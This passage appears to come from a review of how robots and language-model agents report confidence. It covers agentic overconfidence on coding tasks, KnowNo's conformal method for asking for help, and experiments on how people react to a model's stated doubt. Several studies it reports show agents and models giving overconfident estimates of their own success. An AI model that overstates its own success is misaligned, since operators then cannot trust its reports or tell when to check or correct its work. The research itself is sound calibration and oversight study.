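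Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested verbalized confidence on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). A second agent, running on the same model as the one that wrote the patch, estimated the chance of success before the work began, during the work, or after reading the finished patch. In one version of the final review, they told the second agent to look for bugs first.

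| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is far too high. Discrimination was also poor. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Chance level is 0.5, and the ordinary final reviews scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work scored slightly higher, from 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewing agent's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

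A statistical correction reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's final reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not change the order of the estimates. Their AUROC was 0.58, so the corrected estimates would mostly stay near the average success rate of 35% and would hardly help an operator decide which patches to check.

For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, although these improvements in discrimination were not significant either. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, explaining that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the patch did fail. An operator could have checked that explanation in the code, much as a robot operator could check for dust in the camera picture.

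Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved problems in geometry. The model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. The selection may explain some of the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overrated.

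The estimates still had some value for choosing between problems. The model solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. A mathematician might reasonably use these estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not whether a problem is worth trying.

Training can improve an agent's reports. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had small agents state their confidence at every step of tasks in simulated text worlds and an online shop. Training rewarded each statement according to how the whole attempt ended:

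reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent will succeed 30% of the time from its current position, stating 30% earns an average reward of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43. The agent therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success.

In one of the text worlds, this kind of training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The trained agent could often predict at the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Similarly, a robot might rate dusty corridors as difficult but fail to detect that its current run through one is going wrong.

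Hathidara also compared the reports with a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and how much it had written. In two of the three settings, this predictor distinguished successful runs from failed ones at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did. Any new confidence display for agents should outperform such a predictor, because an operator can already see when a run is taking a long time.

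### How KnowNo decides when to ask for help

Robots that use language models to plan their actions belong to both fields. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that uses a language model's unreliable confidence to determine whether the robot should act or ask. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model's token probabilities then give a confidence for each option.

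KnowNo needs a threshold for deciding which options are still plausible. It gets one from conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers. Suppose there are nine such cases, and the model gave the correct option these confidences:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

The designer wants the set of plausible options to include the correct one at least 80% of the time. With *N* past cases and an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the confidence in position

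⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting down from the highest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.30. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions among the old ones, so the correct option has at least an 80% chance of reaching the threshold.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Plausible at 0.30 | Robot's response |
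|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55 | 0.35 | Both | Asks which bowl |
| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.82 | 0.13 | Plastic | Acts |

If the designer wants 90% instead, the threshold drops to the ninth value, 0.10. Both bowls then count as plausible even after the clear instruction, so the robot asks an unnecessary question.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because the threshold depends on how the model did in past cases. With a worse model, KnowNo keeps the guarantee by asking for help more often. In tests without a real robot, it asked for help on 86% of kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67% with the better of two versions of Google's PaLM 2.

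With only nine past cases, an unlucky selection could set the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and chose the threshold so that they could be 99% sure of reaching the target on new tasks. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for roughly 89% on the past cases.

For a task with several steps, the score for the whole sequence is the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The guarantee then covers the entire plan. If it covered each step separately at 85%, and errors were independent, a five-step plan would be fully correct only 44% of the time.

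### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo's guarantee of 85% success applies to the robot and the person together. In kitchen tests with a real robot, KnowNo produced a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials and acted alone in the other 33%. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it acted alone, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong. The guarantee does not rule this out, so an operator cannot assume an 85% chance of success when the robot acts without asking.

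The guarantee also depends on the robot perceiving the objects correctly and being able to carry out its plan. Although 87% of the kitchen robot's plans were correct, it completed only 76% of the tasks. New tasks must also resemble the past ones, so a threshold set in tidy kitchens may fail in a cluttered one.

Ren and colleagues also assume that people always answer correctly. But people can be wrong, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. With 67% of tasks leading to a question, a helper who answers 5% of questions wrongly would cause about three tasks in every 100 to fail.

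Later work has mostly changed what happens when the robot is uncertain. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates uncertainty about what the robot sees from uncertainty about what to do. If the robot can't see clearly, it can look again before asking a person. *CovNav* (2026) describes a follow-up by Ren and others in which a robot explores a building to answer questions about it and uses the number of plausible answers to decide whether to keep exploring. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for conformal prediction when training the language model, which leaves fewer plausible options and reduces requests for help.

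These changes could save operators a lot of work. In a multi-step food-sorting test, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. One person supervising ten agents that asked at that rate would have to answer 116 questions if each agent took 20 steps.

### Experiments on people who read a model's answers

KnowNo stops and waits for an answer, whereas a model that only states its doubt leaves the reader to decide what to do about it. Two large experiments tested how well people make that decision. The experiments used older models, but their main results concern how people respond to wording.

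In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were correct. They saw each answer with or without an explanation, but never the model's internal confidence. That confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates reached an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

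Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, they found that people judged the answers more accurately. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would give, because nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

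In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording improved participants' judgement but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In terms of the takeover rule, *M(r)* was no higher than *A(r)*, so recognising a doubtful answer gave them no reason to replace it with their own.

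Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave people a better alternative, which was to search the web. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the doubt at random, so it was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

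| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No answers from the system | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

(The last row shows how often people reached the same answer by themselves. The overall figures come from a separate statistical model, so they are not exact averages of the other columns.)

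First-person doubt significantly improved accuracy, while the improvement from impersonal doubt was not significant. But people with no system did at least as well as any other group. A system that was wrong half the time did harm even when it expressed doubt, because people still accepted about half of its wrong answers.

Random doubt helped partly because the system was so inaccurate. In the impersonal group, expressing doubt before an answer reduced agreement with right answers by about 12 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 15. If people always reacted this way, random doubt would improve their accuracy only when the system was right less than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, it would lower their accuracy on the doubted answers by about nine points. The experiment therefore supports expressing doubt about answers that are likely to be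 wrong more than adding doubt everywhere.

Newer studies vary which part of the answer is marked as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on single tokens made people more likely to agree with the model but no better at finding errors. Marking it on relations within the answer made them follow links or search the web less often. The researchers warn that people may rely on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking the answer. One possible reason is that unmarked words seem to have been checked already.

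*PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment with a different result, in which token-level uncertainty reduced overreliance. However, it often slowed people down and did not reliably make their reliance more appropriate. Both results suggest that designers should measure how often people agree with right answers and with wrong answers separately.

### How far the robot findings carry over

None of these language-model experiments was designed to test the robot findings, so any comparison between the two is an inference. The evidence is strongest for two robot findings: that control can change while trust does not, and that people follow inaccurate reports.

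In the slalom experiments, people with a confidence indicator divided the driving better but reported no more trust. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' study, participants in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of doubted answers and 85% of the others, but they considered the system no less trustworthy than people who saw no doubt did. First-person doubt also left these beliefs unchanged, but it made people less willing to use the system again. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study with the reverse result, in which displaying confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. The language-model evidence therefore confirms that trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

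People in the grid world followed random confidence reports, and Kim and colleagues' participants responded to random doubt. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, Kim and colleagues' participants were more likely to search the web (34% compared with 23%) and less likely to say they had used the system's answer. They still agreed with most doubted answers. In both experiments, people acted on uncertainty reports without knowing whether they were accurate. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people would eventually learn to ignore random reports.

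Robot reports also become outdated when conditions change, and engineers respond by updating them. Evidence from coding agents suggests that a newer report is not always better. Kaddour and colleagues collected confidence estimates when the agent was a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell at least as far on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted good work as often as bad work. Gemini's later estimates separated successes from failures somewhat better than its early ones. How people respond to an agent's outdated report is still unknown, since Kim and Steyvers and their colleagues tested only single answers.

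The evidence about effort is mixed. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about 21% longer on answers with impersonal doubt than on others, but the groups shown doubt spent no more time in total than the group shown none. Participants may have shifted effort from answers without doubt to answers with it, which would be useful if the doubt were accurate. In the slalom and health-bar experiments, by contrast, the indicator came with extra workload or more errors on a second task. But a robot operator has to watch an indicator throughout the run, whereas a reader sees each doubt once. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to measure the workload of people who supervise agents for hours.

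For agents, as for robots, an overall success rate does not show which individual attempts are likely to succeed. A mathematician who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved about 10% of its chosen problems could not tell which ones to try. With the individual estimates, she could start with a group in which it solved 24%. This supports the finding that individual estimates are more informative than an overall rate. However, none of these experiments tested how people respond to a stated overall rate compared with confidence for each answer.

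### Where agents differ from robots

The slalom robot's indicator had three levels, but a language model can express confidence in many ways. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". A model might use the last two phrases interchangeably, with no difference in its chance of being right. A designer could avoid this by having the software choose from a few fixed phrases, each tied to a measured success rate.

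The text that accompanies a language model's stated uncertainty also affects how confident people feel, whereas a robot's confidence report comes without a persuasive argument for the robot's choice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and some said the answers "sounded reasonable".

Operators can also compare a robot's report with its movement. If the screen shows 90% confidence while the robot is pressed against a wall, the operator knows something is wrong. A language-model agent's faulty patch may look just like a good one, so the operator has to run tests, read the code or check the sources. An agent's confidence report may influence her more than a robot's would because she has less evidence to compare it with. This extrapolates from the robot studies and would be worth testing by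 giving some operators a visible record of the agent's failed tests and repeated steps.

The slalom robot's operator had about seven seconds to check each label, but an agent could change several files in that time. Kaddour and colleagues' runs lasted up to about 15 minutes, and few operators would read every step. For fast or irreversible actions, a system that stops and asks, as KnowNo does, seems safer than a confidence display that someone has to watch. Pausing a coding agent also usually does less harm than stopping a taxi in the middle of a junction, but agents that ask too often could still create a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

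A robot that calculates its confidence by simulation can misjudge it because its model of the world is wrong. A language model's stated confidence also depends on what its training rewarded. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer answers that sound certain, so training on their preferences can reward certainty. It also reports that models writing in English are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. Training on outcomes, as in Hathidara's experiments, gives a better incentive, but it can make other confidence measures less reliable. Before training, the spread of token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, in two of the three settings, the agent's token probabilities tended to be most concentrated on runs that failed. Developers would therefore have to retest every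 confidence measure after each round of training.

A language-model agent's errors can also take much longer to appear than a robot's. A robot's wrong turn is visible within seconds, but a mistake in a login page may go unnoticed until a particular customer tries to sign in. An operator who accepts 50 patches and hears about two faults months later cannot learn quickly which of the agent's reports to believe, unlike the people who judged image classifiers in Warmsley and colleagues' study. She may even take the months without news of a fault as evidence that the agent's reports were accurate.

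Developers could test an agent on tasks with known outcomes and publish how often it succeeds at each level of stated confidence. Khaitan and colleagues' results show what such a record might look like. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved 5% of the problems it rated at 50 to 59%, 18% of those it rated at 70 to 79%, and 38% of those it rated at 80 to 89%. A mathematician could use these figures to reinterpret a new estimate of 80%, but the 38% figure comes from only eight problems. The record would also be of little use for judging a different model or another kind of task.
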